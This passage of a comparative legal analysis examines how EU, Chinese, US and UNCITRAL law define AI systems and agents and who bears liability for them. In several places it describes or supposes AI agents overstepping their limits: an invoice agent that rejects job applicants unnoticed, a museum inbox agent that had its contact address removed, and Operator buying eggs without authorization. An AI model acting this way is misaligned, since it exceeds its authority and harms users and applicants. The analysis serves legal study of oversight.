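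A minimax chess program searches several moves ahead and picks the move that leaves it best off if its opponent always makes the most damaging reply. In its classical form, it scores positions with a formula that its programmers wrote. Article 3(1) seems to cover it, because it has an explicit objective and works out from the board which move to make. The Commission excludes it as a "classical heuristic" that needs no prior learning from data. This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, which recognises logic- and knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning. The Commission's own list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches includes "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a search method. A court might well disagree with the Commission. The exclusion could matter outside chess, because a program that searches through options and scores them with a formula its programmers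 wrote could also allocate hospital beds.

The Commission uses a spam filter as an example of supervised learning. People label emails as spam or not, and the filter learns patterns that it applies to new ones. Such a filter is an AI system under the Act, whereas one that only blocks a fixed list of words would not be. The provider of the learning filter will normally have no duties under the Act, because most AI systems fall outside the categories that carry them.

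A chatbot responds only when a user prompts it, but it generates the answer itself, and that is enough to count as autonomy under the Act. Its provider has to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes AI agents that read invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment. If a small company gives such an agent access to its bank account and the agent pays without approval, its payments are decisions in the Commission's sense. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions are "sufficient" to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen,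 the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a similar answer in April 2026.

Being covered by the Act gives the payment agent's provider few duties. Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system's area of use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, determines whether it is high-risk. Paying suppliers is not one of these areas. Autonomy does not affect the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot remove a system's high-risk status. By the same reasoning, the absence of a human does not make a system high-risk. Even if the agent could empty the account, its provider would owe little more under the AI Act than the chatbot's provider does, although other laws on payments and data would apply.

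Autonomy matters more for the general-purpose model inside an agent. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can decide whether regulators designate it as posing systemic risk. The provider of a designated model has further duties to assess and reduce that risk.

### Exclusions based on performance and custom

The chess program is one of several questionable exclusions. The Commission concedes that some systems, including certain ones based on linear or logistic regression, can infer, but excludes them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that one sign of this is that people have used the system in an established way for many years. It also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, and gives that performance as the reason.

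Article 3(1) does not mention a system's performance or how long its method has been in use, and both are poor tests of whether a system is AI. If a bank trained a large neural network to score loan applicants and it did no better than a simple average, a literal reading of a performance test would place the network outside the Act, even though applicants need more protection from a bad system than from a good one. The age of a method does not show whether it infers, and if long use were enough to exclude a method, language models would eventually cease to be AI.

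The Commission has a partial answer. Recital 12 requires AI to be distinguished from "simpler traditional software systems", and the word "infer" does not distinguish them clearly, since fitting a line through data points is already a kind of inference. Long use is only an indication that a system falls outside the definition, and the Commission warns in the guidelines against applying the definition mechanically. Its examples of excluded prediction systems are also modest, such as a shop's estimate of how many items it will sell each day. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines as it gains experience, according to its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025).

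This answer works if the exclusions are examples of trivial software, but not if companies can rely on them as rules. Including a trivial system in the definition places little burden on its maker, because the Act imposes no duties on most AI systems. But if a credit-scoring system were excluded, none of the protections for high-risk systems would apply to it. This imbalance would give a court reason to read the exclusions narrowly.

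### Who bears the duties

The Act assumes that AI systems are tools but does not make this a legal rule. It defines both the provider and the deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". An AI system is none of these unless some other law makes it a legal person, which the Act does not rule out. If a member state gave an AI system legal personhood, the wording would apparently allow that system to be the deployer of another one.

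The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using the system for a personal, non-professional activity. If a shopper in Lyon uses an agent to shop for her own groceries and it buys them without asking her, there is a provider but no deployer. The journalist who tested Operator for an article might have counted as a deployer.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that the Act nevertheless treats AI systems as intentional agents in places. Its main evidence is Article 5's ban on manipulation, which covers systems that deploy "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and the accompanying recital. It proposes that regulators ask only what outputs a system produced and which humans configured it. The paper is right about the grammar, since the system is the subject of the verb "deploys". But the ban applies to marketing such a system, putting it into service or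 using it, and only persons do those things. A manipulative effect can be enough, and the recital does not require the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, so an authority could enforce the ban without asking what the system intended.

The Act discusses human beings most prominently in Article 14, which covers the oversight of high-risk systems. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The provider builds some of these oversight measures into the system and leaves others for the deployer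 to carry out.

The strictness of oversight must match the system's level of autonomy, among other factors. Nearly every system meets the autonomy threshold in the definition, but here the degree of autonomy matters, and the law may require closer human oversight of systems that need less human involvement to function. The recital on oversight, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". This wording is striking in a law that treats AI as a product, because few products try to override their own constraints. It recognises that the system may work against the people in charge of it, though it does not attribute a will to the system.

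A person may not be able to stop an agent in time. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that agents act at superhuman speed and that some of their actions, such as placing orders or executing transactions, may be impossible to undo. Article 14 requires that a system can halt in a "safe state", but an agent that has just transferred money may have no such state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati would rely more on automated logging and anomaly detection. Article 14 does not prevent providers from using such tools, and it already requires that overseers can detect anomalies. The objection is stronger against the idea that oversight depends on human attention, because a person watching a screen is unlikely to stop a payment that takes a fraction of a second.

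Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and left Article 3(1) unchanged.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including Article 3(1), and most of the bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with some older systems having until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
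| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### When an agent leaves its intended purpose

Because the main duties follow the intended purpose, the Act has most trouble with an agent that takes on work its provider never described. Suppose that the company with the payment agent tells it to deal with whatever arrives in the accounts inbox. Some job applications arrive there by mistake. The agent ranks the applicants and sends rejections to the weakest, which is a high-risk use under Annex III, and for a week nobody notices. (Suppose also that the high-risk rules already apply.)

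Whether the agent was high-risk from the beginning depends largely on how the provider presented it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses has in effect included those uses in the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude them if the marketing promotes them. So if the provider sold the agent as an assistant for any office task, the agent was probably high-risk from the beginning, and the provider should have prepared for its use in recruitment.

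Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome the Commission's draft as much-needed clarity, because it had been uncertain whether authorities could look beyond a provider's stated intentions. Under the draft, providers of general agents must either limit their products convincingly or meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

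Article 25 is relevant if the provider consistently marketed the agent only for paying invoices. A deployer or other third party that modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under the digital omnibus, the original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must share documentation and known failure modes and give technical access. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

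This works well if a manager at the company told the agent to screen applicants. It may also work if she discovered the screening and let it continue. But during the week when nobody noticed, no person modified the purpose. The agent changed what it was doing, and the third parties covered by Article 25 do not include agents. The system formally remained an invoice system, outside the high-risk rules, while it was rejecting applicants.

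Two other concepts in the Act nearly fill this gap. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so it does not always require human error. But only providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of such misuse, and the invoice agent's provider was not one. "Substantial modification" means a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The definition does not specify who makes the change, so a change in the agent's own behaviour might qualify. But this concept also applies only to systems that have gone through the high-risk assessment.

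*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that agents that are already high-risk cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Providers would have to keep such agents off the market, or at least make the drift traceable. Regulators could defend that severe result, but it does not apply to the invoice agent.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) makes two broader criticisms. The first is that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer takes an openly available model, adds software that lets the model act in repeated steps, and connects it to a live database. The Act covers this case better than the paper suggests, because a company that builds an agent from someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is itself the provider of the agent, while the model's maker has separate duties for the model. The second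 criticism, of a static intended purpose, is more convincing, because an agent can pursue its objective in ways that nobody described in advance.

In the job applications case, the provider and the company, which might both be responsible, are easy to identify. The responsible-person assumption holds to that extent, and the rejected applicants may have claims under discrimination or product liability law. But neither company had the duties of a provider of a recruitment system during that week. The Commission could address such cases in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25. One option would be to treat a deployer that tells an agent it may choose its own tasks as having modified the intended purpose from the moment it gives that instruction.

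## How Chinese rules define AI services and AI agents

China has no general statute on AI, so it has no single definition comparable to the one in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In September, the Supreme People's Court still noted that the country had no dedicated AI law when it announced its guidance on AI disputes in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Regulators have instead written rules for particular services as those services appeared, and each set defines only the service it covers.

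### Definitions by service and output

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a lawyers' survey of Chinese AI regulation, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. These cover algorithms that generate content, push personalised items, rank, search or make dispatch decisions. An algorithm that can dispatch a courier without anyone's approval makes a decision in the European Commission's sense. The Chinese rules put the duties on whoever provides the service, however independently the algorithm works. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, voices, images or virtual characters, and extend some duties to the companies that supply the technology.

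The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, follow the same pattern. They define generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The provider of a public service is legally responsible for the output as a producer of online content, even when a user writes the prompt and the model composes the text. Chinese internet regulation had already created this role for people and firms that publish content. The Measures therefore make the tool assumption without mentioning autonomy or objectives in their definition.

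Shenzhen's 2022 regulation to promote its AI industry defines AI in general as the use of computers, or devices they control, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence through methods such as perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction. "Simulate" and "extend" suggest different things about agency. A program that simulates a negotiator could negotiate unsupervised, whereas an extension needs someone whose intelligence it extends. Because "or" joins the verbs, a system that only simulates would qualify. The distinction has little practical effect, since the regulation mainly aims to support an industry, not to decide who pays for harm.

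### What counts as an agent in the Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the document's definition of an agent as an intelligent system "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

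The Chinese definition lists five abilities, whereas the EU Act's notion of autonomy concerns how far a system operates without people. A thermostat with a fixed rule perceives the temperature and acts on it but remembers nothing, so it probably falls outside the Chinese definition. A chatbot that only answers questions arguably lacks the ability to execute tasks. An agent that reads invoices and pays them has all five abilities.

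The Opinions do not explain "autonomous". Meng and Liu (2026) offer one explanation in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to agents in the justice system that a Shenzhen court produced with three research institutions. They describe an agent's autonomy as its ability to devise strategies and steps as it goes to complete a task. This is more than operational autonomy, because a machine can run unattended without devising anything, but less than self-government, because the agent is given its task. The museum's inbox agent, which reduced its backlog by having the contact address removed from the website, was autonomous in this sense. The guide has no authority over how anyone reads the Opinions, but its account fits a definition that includes decision-making.

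The five abilities also come fairly close to what philosophers mean by an agent. Perception and memory could give a system a picture of the world, and decision-making and execution could let it act on that picture. However, the definition does not mention goals, so it leaves open whether they must originate with a human. A system that drifted towards a goal nobody gave it would still be an agent under the Opinions.

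The tool assumption is easier to find, since the same sentence describes agents as an important form of AI "products and services". Geopolitechs sees regulators preparing for a future in which AI is no longer just a tool but something like a semi-autonomous digital actor. The Opinions do discuss agents that identify themselves, cooperate and make payments, but none of their 38 items gives an agent any rights or makes it answerable for anything.

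### Two Chinese words for "agent"

The English word "agent" has a legal meaning that the Chinese term in the Opinions lacks. The Opinions use *zhinengti* (智能体), literally "intelligent entity", as the bilingual version from Sinocism shows. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) contrasts this word with terms built on *daili* (代理), such as *zhineng daili* (智能代理), "intelligent agent". *Daili* can mean a representative or proxy and implies acting on someone's behalf. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, used both *zhinengti* and *zhineng daili* in a 2024 report and used *zhineng daili* in a 2025 standard.

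*Daili* is also the word for agency in China's Civil Code. A *dailiren* performs legal acts in a principal's name, and those acts bind the principal if they fall within the *dailiren*'s authority. Calling a program *zhineng daili* therefore raises the questions of who its principal is and how much authority it has. Those questions don't arise with *zhinengti*, because an entity need not represent anybody.

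By using *zhinengti*, the Opinions avoid the legal sense of "agent" but lean towards the philosophical one, since DigiChina groups the word with terms that emphasise a system's independence as an actor in the world. This is weak evidence of intention, because *zhinengti* was already common in Chinese technical writing. The official interview that accompanied the Opinions still uses the vocabulary of authority. In the text given in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of the internet regulator attributes several risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Among them are *yuequan* (越权) operations, a term that fits both a clerk who exceeds her authority and a program that gets past its access controls.

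### Which decisions an agent may take

Item 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and agents must not go beyond what users have authorized.

The Opinions do not assign any task to any of these classes. Later rules, technical standards or the companies themselves will have to do that. For three ordinary tasks, the sorting might look like this:

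| Task | Reserved to the user | Needs authorization | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill | Taking out a loan to cover it | Making the payment | Reading the bill and checking the amount |
| Deleting files | Erasing the only copy of family photographs | Deleting old documents from a list the user has seen | Clearing temporary files the agent made |
| Signing a contract | Accepting a job | Buying a named item below a set price | Comparing the terms on offer |

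The regulators evidently do not want to require users to pay bills themselves, because item 22 promotes agents that do it. But they do not make clear how specific an authorization has to be. Suppose that in January a tenant tells her agent to pay the electricity bill every month, up to 500 yuan. The July payment is authorized, because she allowed it in January, and also autonomous, because the agent makes it without asking her. If a standing instruction is enough, one that is broad enough ("deal with my household bills") could let the agent make nearly every payment without asking. Otherwise the agent has to ask every month, and the tenant may as well pay the bill herself. The eggs that Operator bought are an easier case, because the journalist had never asked for a purchase, and Operator's access to a card did not authorize one.

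Deleting files raises a different problem because the agent may have to judge the facts that determine which class a deletion belongs to. An agent that mistakes a folder of originals for duplicates will delete them without asking. The requirement to ask is meant to check the agent's judgement, but here it depends on that judgement. It would be safer to enforce the boundary outside the agent, for example with an operating system that requires a person to confirm any permanent deletion. Item 7 calls for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails", which could include such a design.

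A rule that only the user can make contracts would be too broad, because every online purchase is a contract and the Opinions encourage AI agents to help with shopping. The Civil Code offers a narrower model. A person can have a representative buy a sofa for her, but she must act herself when the law, an agreement or the nature of the act requires it, as with marriage.

The user's final say is the hardest part of item 6 to apply. It resembles the EU's requirement that people be able to override high-risk systems, and has a similar weakness. If the agent has deleted files that are still in a recycle bin, the user can exercise her final say afterwards by restoring them. If it has paid a bill or concluded a contract, a third party is involved, and the Opinions don't oblige a seller to undo a sale because the buyer disagrees with her agent's decision. In those cases the user must have her say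 before the agent acts, so a decision left to the agent becomes one that needs authorization. Otherwise, she can only stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

Many Chinese experts are relaxed about agents escaping control, according to Geopolitechs. They think that alarming scenarios depend on agents having unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can prevent this with computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and shutdown mechanisms. These limits restrict how much an agent can do but reveal little about why it acts. A ceiling of 500 yuan limits what the tenant can lose on one bill, but the museum's agents needed no money or unusual access to make the contact address disappear.

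### Registration and digital identity

Item 4 proposes exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities, make them searchable and list their declared capabilities. The platforms would also support enquiries about an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and certificates. Later, on 26 June 2026, the market regulator published seven parts of a national standard on how agents connect, including rules for identity codes. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the aim is a unified identity system for all AI agents.

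An AI agent's identity code could work like a car's number plate, which lets the police find the car's keeper without implying that the car has duties. This is a better comparison than "ID card", which suggests that the agent is a person. The code would help retailers that may recognise the company behind an agent but not which agent placed an order. It would also make it more often true that a responsible person can be identified, as the rules assume.

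How much a register helps depends on what it records and which agents it covers. The Opinions mention developers but not users, and in a dispute over a payment the shop mostly needs to know whose agent it was dealing with. A register also doesn't help with agents run outside the system. Some of the remaining work is voluntary. In November 2026 twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a "self-discipline convention" with eight measures, including ways to verify agents and establish trust in them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

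### Whether the Opinions are binding

The Opinions are a policy document, not a statute. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), republished on the central government's website, calls them "guidelines". They contain no effective date and no penalties, and many items are instructions for officials to "explore", "study" or "encourage" something. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026) records their adoption on 8 May and also gives no effective date.

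At least one secondary account nevertheless gives 15 July 2026 as the date they become enforceable. That is when a different instrument, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, came into force, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The Measures were issued on 10 April as Order No. 21, according to City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that work assistants and customer service are outside their scope if they involve no such interaction.

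The two documents are easy to confuse, both because the three bodies behind the Opinions are also among the five behind the Measures and because of the word "agent". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported in early July that the companies behind two of China's best-known chatbots planned to close the chatbots' "AI agent" functions on 15 July. Some users objected because the agents had kept them company for a long time, which suggests that the agents were closer to companions than to software that pays bills.

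The Opinions can still matter. For sensitive sectors, item 11 has regulators decide where agents may operate and impose filing, testing and product recalls, although their power to do so must come from existing law. For office work and daily entertainment, it relies on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The tenant whose agent overspent probably could not sue under item 6 alone, but she might argue that a provider who ignored it was careless, and liability under Chinese law usually depends on carelessness.

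### Civil subjects and a chatbot's promise

The Civil Code recognises three kinds of civil subject, its term for those who can hold rights and duties in private law: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. The last group includes partnerships, which are not legal persons but can make contracts in their own names, so the Code already accepts something short of full legal personality. But these organisations are all run by people, and an AI system belongs to none of the three kinds.

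The Hangzhou Internet Court had to apply these categories after a chatbot promised a user money. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports that on 29 June 2025 the user asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

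He lost. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025. December must be right, because CTILS cites the court's own announcement, published on 29 December, that the judgment had taken effect.

The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the provider:

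- AI is not a civil subject, so it can't be the messenger, agent (*dailiren*) or representative for anyone's declaration of intent.
- The provider had not used the model as a tool to form or communicate such a declaration.
- Neither common opinion nor business custom gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The provider had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

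Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment Song and Wu print, thinks that asking whether AI can declare an intention is in substance asking whether AI is a civil subject. That is right for an intention of the AI's own, but it doesn't settle whether the words counted as the provider's. A vending machine is not a civil subject either, and its owner still has to supply the drink. The court seems to have recognised this, since it gave three other reasons that would be unnecessary if the first were enough.

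For those same reasons, a similar case could end differently. A shop that sets up an agent to approve refunds is using it as a tool to communicate the shop's own decisions, and a customer has better grounds to rely on it than on a general chatbot talking about universities. Common opinion may also change, particularly if companies follow item 24 of the Opinions and put agents in charge of bookings and after-sales service. Common law courts apply other doctrines to chatbot promises, but they also have to decide whether to attribute the chatbot's words to the company.

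The user also claimed that the wrong information had harmed him. The court had to choose between product liability, which does not require fault, and the ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which does. It chose the ordinary rule because the 2023 Measures describe generative AI as a service. It added that such a service has no fixed use or workable quality standard, that its output is not normally very dangerous, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. It also reasoned that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their models generate. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a human stands behind every output, unless this means only that a human started the process.

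The provider had displayed prominent warnings and used common techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the model consult documents before answering. The court found neither fault nor proven loss. Under the same 2023 Measures, however, the provider is the producer of the content. The two positions are compatible, much as a newspaper may be held responsible for an unlawful advertisement without having to sell the advertised car. The court described a strict duty regarding illegal content but only a duty to take reasonable measures against inaccurate content.

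The case also shows a limit of the responsible-person assumption. Everyone knew who the provider was, and it came to court, but it owed nothing. Identifying a responsible person gives an injured person someone to sue, but under a fault rule she still has to show that the defendant did something wrong.

### How autonomy affects fault

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court extended the fault approach nationwide in 24 provisions on AI disputes. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the provisions are a judicial policy document and do not create new law, but courts give such documents considerable weight. Liability for harm involving AI now depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and responsibility rests with those who develop, provide or use a system, never with the system. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other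 disputes* (2026) reports that a provider can be liable if it learns that its service is generating content that infringes someone's rights and fails to act promptly, and that a user who deliberately induces such content can also be liable.

When judges assess fault, they are to consider the system's autonomy, its transparency, its risks, the precautions taken, and how far the parties could foresee and control those risks. These factors can conflict. The more autonomous an agent is, the more care its provider should take before releasing it, but the less the provider can foresee what it will do. If lack of foresight excused providers, the most autonomous agents would carry the least legal risk for the companies selling them.

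The official commentary seems to resolve the conflict against providers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under the commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. In Chinese liability law, autonomy therefore shifts responsibility from users toward developers and providers, without assigning any to the machine. It has no such role in the EU Act's classification of high-risk systems.

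Leaving a machine unattended does not free its user of responsibility, however. In February 2026 the same court issued a guiding case, which sets a common standard for lower courts, on cars with driver assistance. Drivers remain liable even if they switch on the system and leave the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The car then has a lot of operational autonomy because nobody is at the wheel, but its maker never offered it as a driverless car. If judges treat AI agents similarly, they will need to know which decisions a provider presented as safe to leave to the agent. The three classes in item 6 could show this once someone sorts actual tasks into them.

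## Software as an agent in contract and agency law

China's regulators chose a word for AI agents that has no legal meaning, whereas American drafters borrowed a legal term for software in 1999. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that makes electronic records and signatures as legally valid as paper ones. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automated means that someone uses "independently" to start actions or answer electronic records, at least partly without an individual's review or involvement. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress put almost the same definition into the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. The text on OpenJurist adds only that the review must be absent "at the time of the action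 or response", so a program still qualifies if someone checks its log the next day.

The definition depends on operational autonomy, so it covers simple programs as well as AI agents. The National Conference gives the example of a car maker whose computer orders parts from a supplier when preset conditions are met. The supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment. No human reads these messages, which could call the contract into question because a contract normally requires two parties who agree. Section 14 of UETA resolves this by providing that electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or of the resulting terms.

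According to the official comment, the intention needed for an agreement "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is the traceability assumption applied to contracts. It fits the car maker well, because somebody there decided in advance when to reorder and how much. It fits Operator's purchase of the eggs less well, because the journalist's use of Operator showed only an intention to learn a price.

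In their comment, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", but add that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and writing new instructions for themselves. In that case, courts could interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities, though the drafters do not suggest what that interpretation should be.

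### Attribution to a person

Under both statutes, a contract formed by a program depends on attributing the program's action to a person. E-SIGN (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)) bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". Both provisions leave other law to determine when a program's act counts as a given person's act, and judges developed that law mostly for disputes about human beings.

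According to UETA's comment, section 9 ensures that a record is ascribed to "the person operating or programing the machine" rather than to the machine itself. In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same company, but in the egg incident the journalist operated the machine and OpenAI programmed it. The wording of section 9 alone would fit either, but the comment elsewhere makes the person who uses a tool responsible for its results, which points to the journalist.

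UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, chose between them in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published.

| | UETA and E-SIGN | UNCITRAL model law |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the software | Electronic agent | Automated system |
| Contract that no human reviewed | Can be valid | Can be valid |
| Whose act it is | Left to other law, though UETA's comments treat the program as its user's tool | Whatever procedure the parties agreed, otherwise the person who uses the system for that purpose |
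| Surprising result | Mostly left to the law of mistake | Does not prevent attribution, but an optional article may stop the other party from relying on it |
| Legal force | Federal law, and state law outside New York | None until a country enacts it |

Under the model law, "the person who uses the system" means the person with the strongest link to the action. UNCITRAL lists considerations such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the action or intended it. The accompanying guide acknowledges that it may be hard to trace an AI system's output to anyone's will, but the attribution rule doesn't require this. The model law therefore relies on the tool assumption and the responsible-person assumption, but not on the traceability assumption. That gives it a firmer basis than UETA's comment, which depends on a human intention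 somewhere in the programming.

The drafters also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might imply that the system has a will of its own. The EU AI Act, by contrast, uses both "autonomy" and "decisions" in its definition of an AI system.

### Why an electronic agent is not a legal agent

The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency defines agency as a relationship between two consenting persons. According to one of its comments, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and if one malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument. Most of agency law therefore does not apply to an electronic agent, despite its name.

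If software is a tool rather than an agent, the legal limits on an agent's authority don't apply to it. Suppose a hotel manager sends an employee to buy chairs for up to $500, and the employee orders $5,000 worth. The hotel can refuse to pay unless the manager had given the seller reason to believe that the employee could spend that much, which lawyers call apparent authority. The manager's limit can therefore affect the seller's rights, even though the seller had no part in setting it. If the manager gives the same limit to a program, it is only a setting on a tool. If the program exceeds the limit, the tool has malfunctioned, and the loss falls first on the person who used it.

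An agent's duty of loyalty disappears too. If the employee took a secret commission from the chair seller, he would have to hand it over to the hotel. A shopping program can't owe anyone loyalty. The company that provides it might earn a fee for steering customers towards certain shops, but it owes those customers an agent's loyalty only if it is their agent, and selling them software does not alone make it one.

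Finally, a human agent is personally liable for his own wrongs, and if he makes a contract without authority, the seller can usually claim compensation from him. Software has no assets and cannot be sued. This disadvantages users more than sellers. Under the tool rule, a seller can nearly always hold the user to the contract instead, while the user can neither argue that her agent lacked authority nor sue it. She may have a claim against the provider, which UNCITRAL leaves unaffected, but the provider's terms of service will often limit it.

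### What a chatbot told a passenger

Companies have occasionally tried to avoid responsibility for their own software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused it.

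In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in Moffatt v. Air Canada, a case about information from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to keep the website accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

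Air Canada had not claimed that the chatbot was a legal person. Its argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been one, because an airline is normally liable for what its employees tell customers at the ticket counter. The decision therefore supports the tool assumption less than its fame suggests. It also does not bind other courts, because it came from a small claims tribunal.

The Hangzhou court that refused to enforce a chatbot's promise of compensation reached the opposite result from the Air Canada case, but on rather different facts. The Hangzhou case involved a general-purpose chatbot talking about a university, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about flying with the airline.

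### What a trading program's owner knew

A contract can also depend on what the parties knew, which is hard to establish when a program acts for them. In Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, both sides of a trade were automated. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices from the other orders on the platform. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its software off from outside market data, and most of the orders disappeared. The platform then began to close out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, by buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program, lacking data, had switched to a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate.

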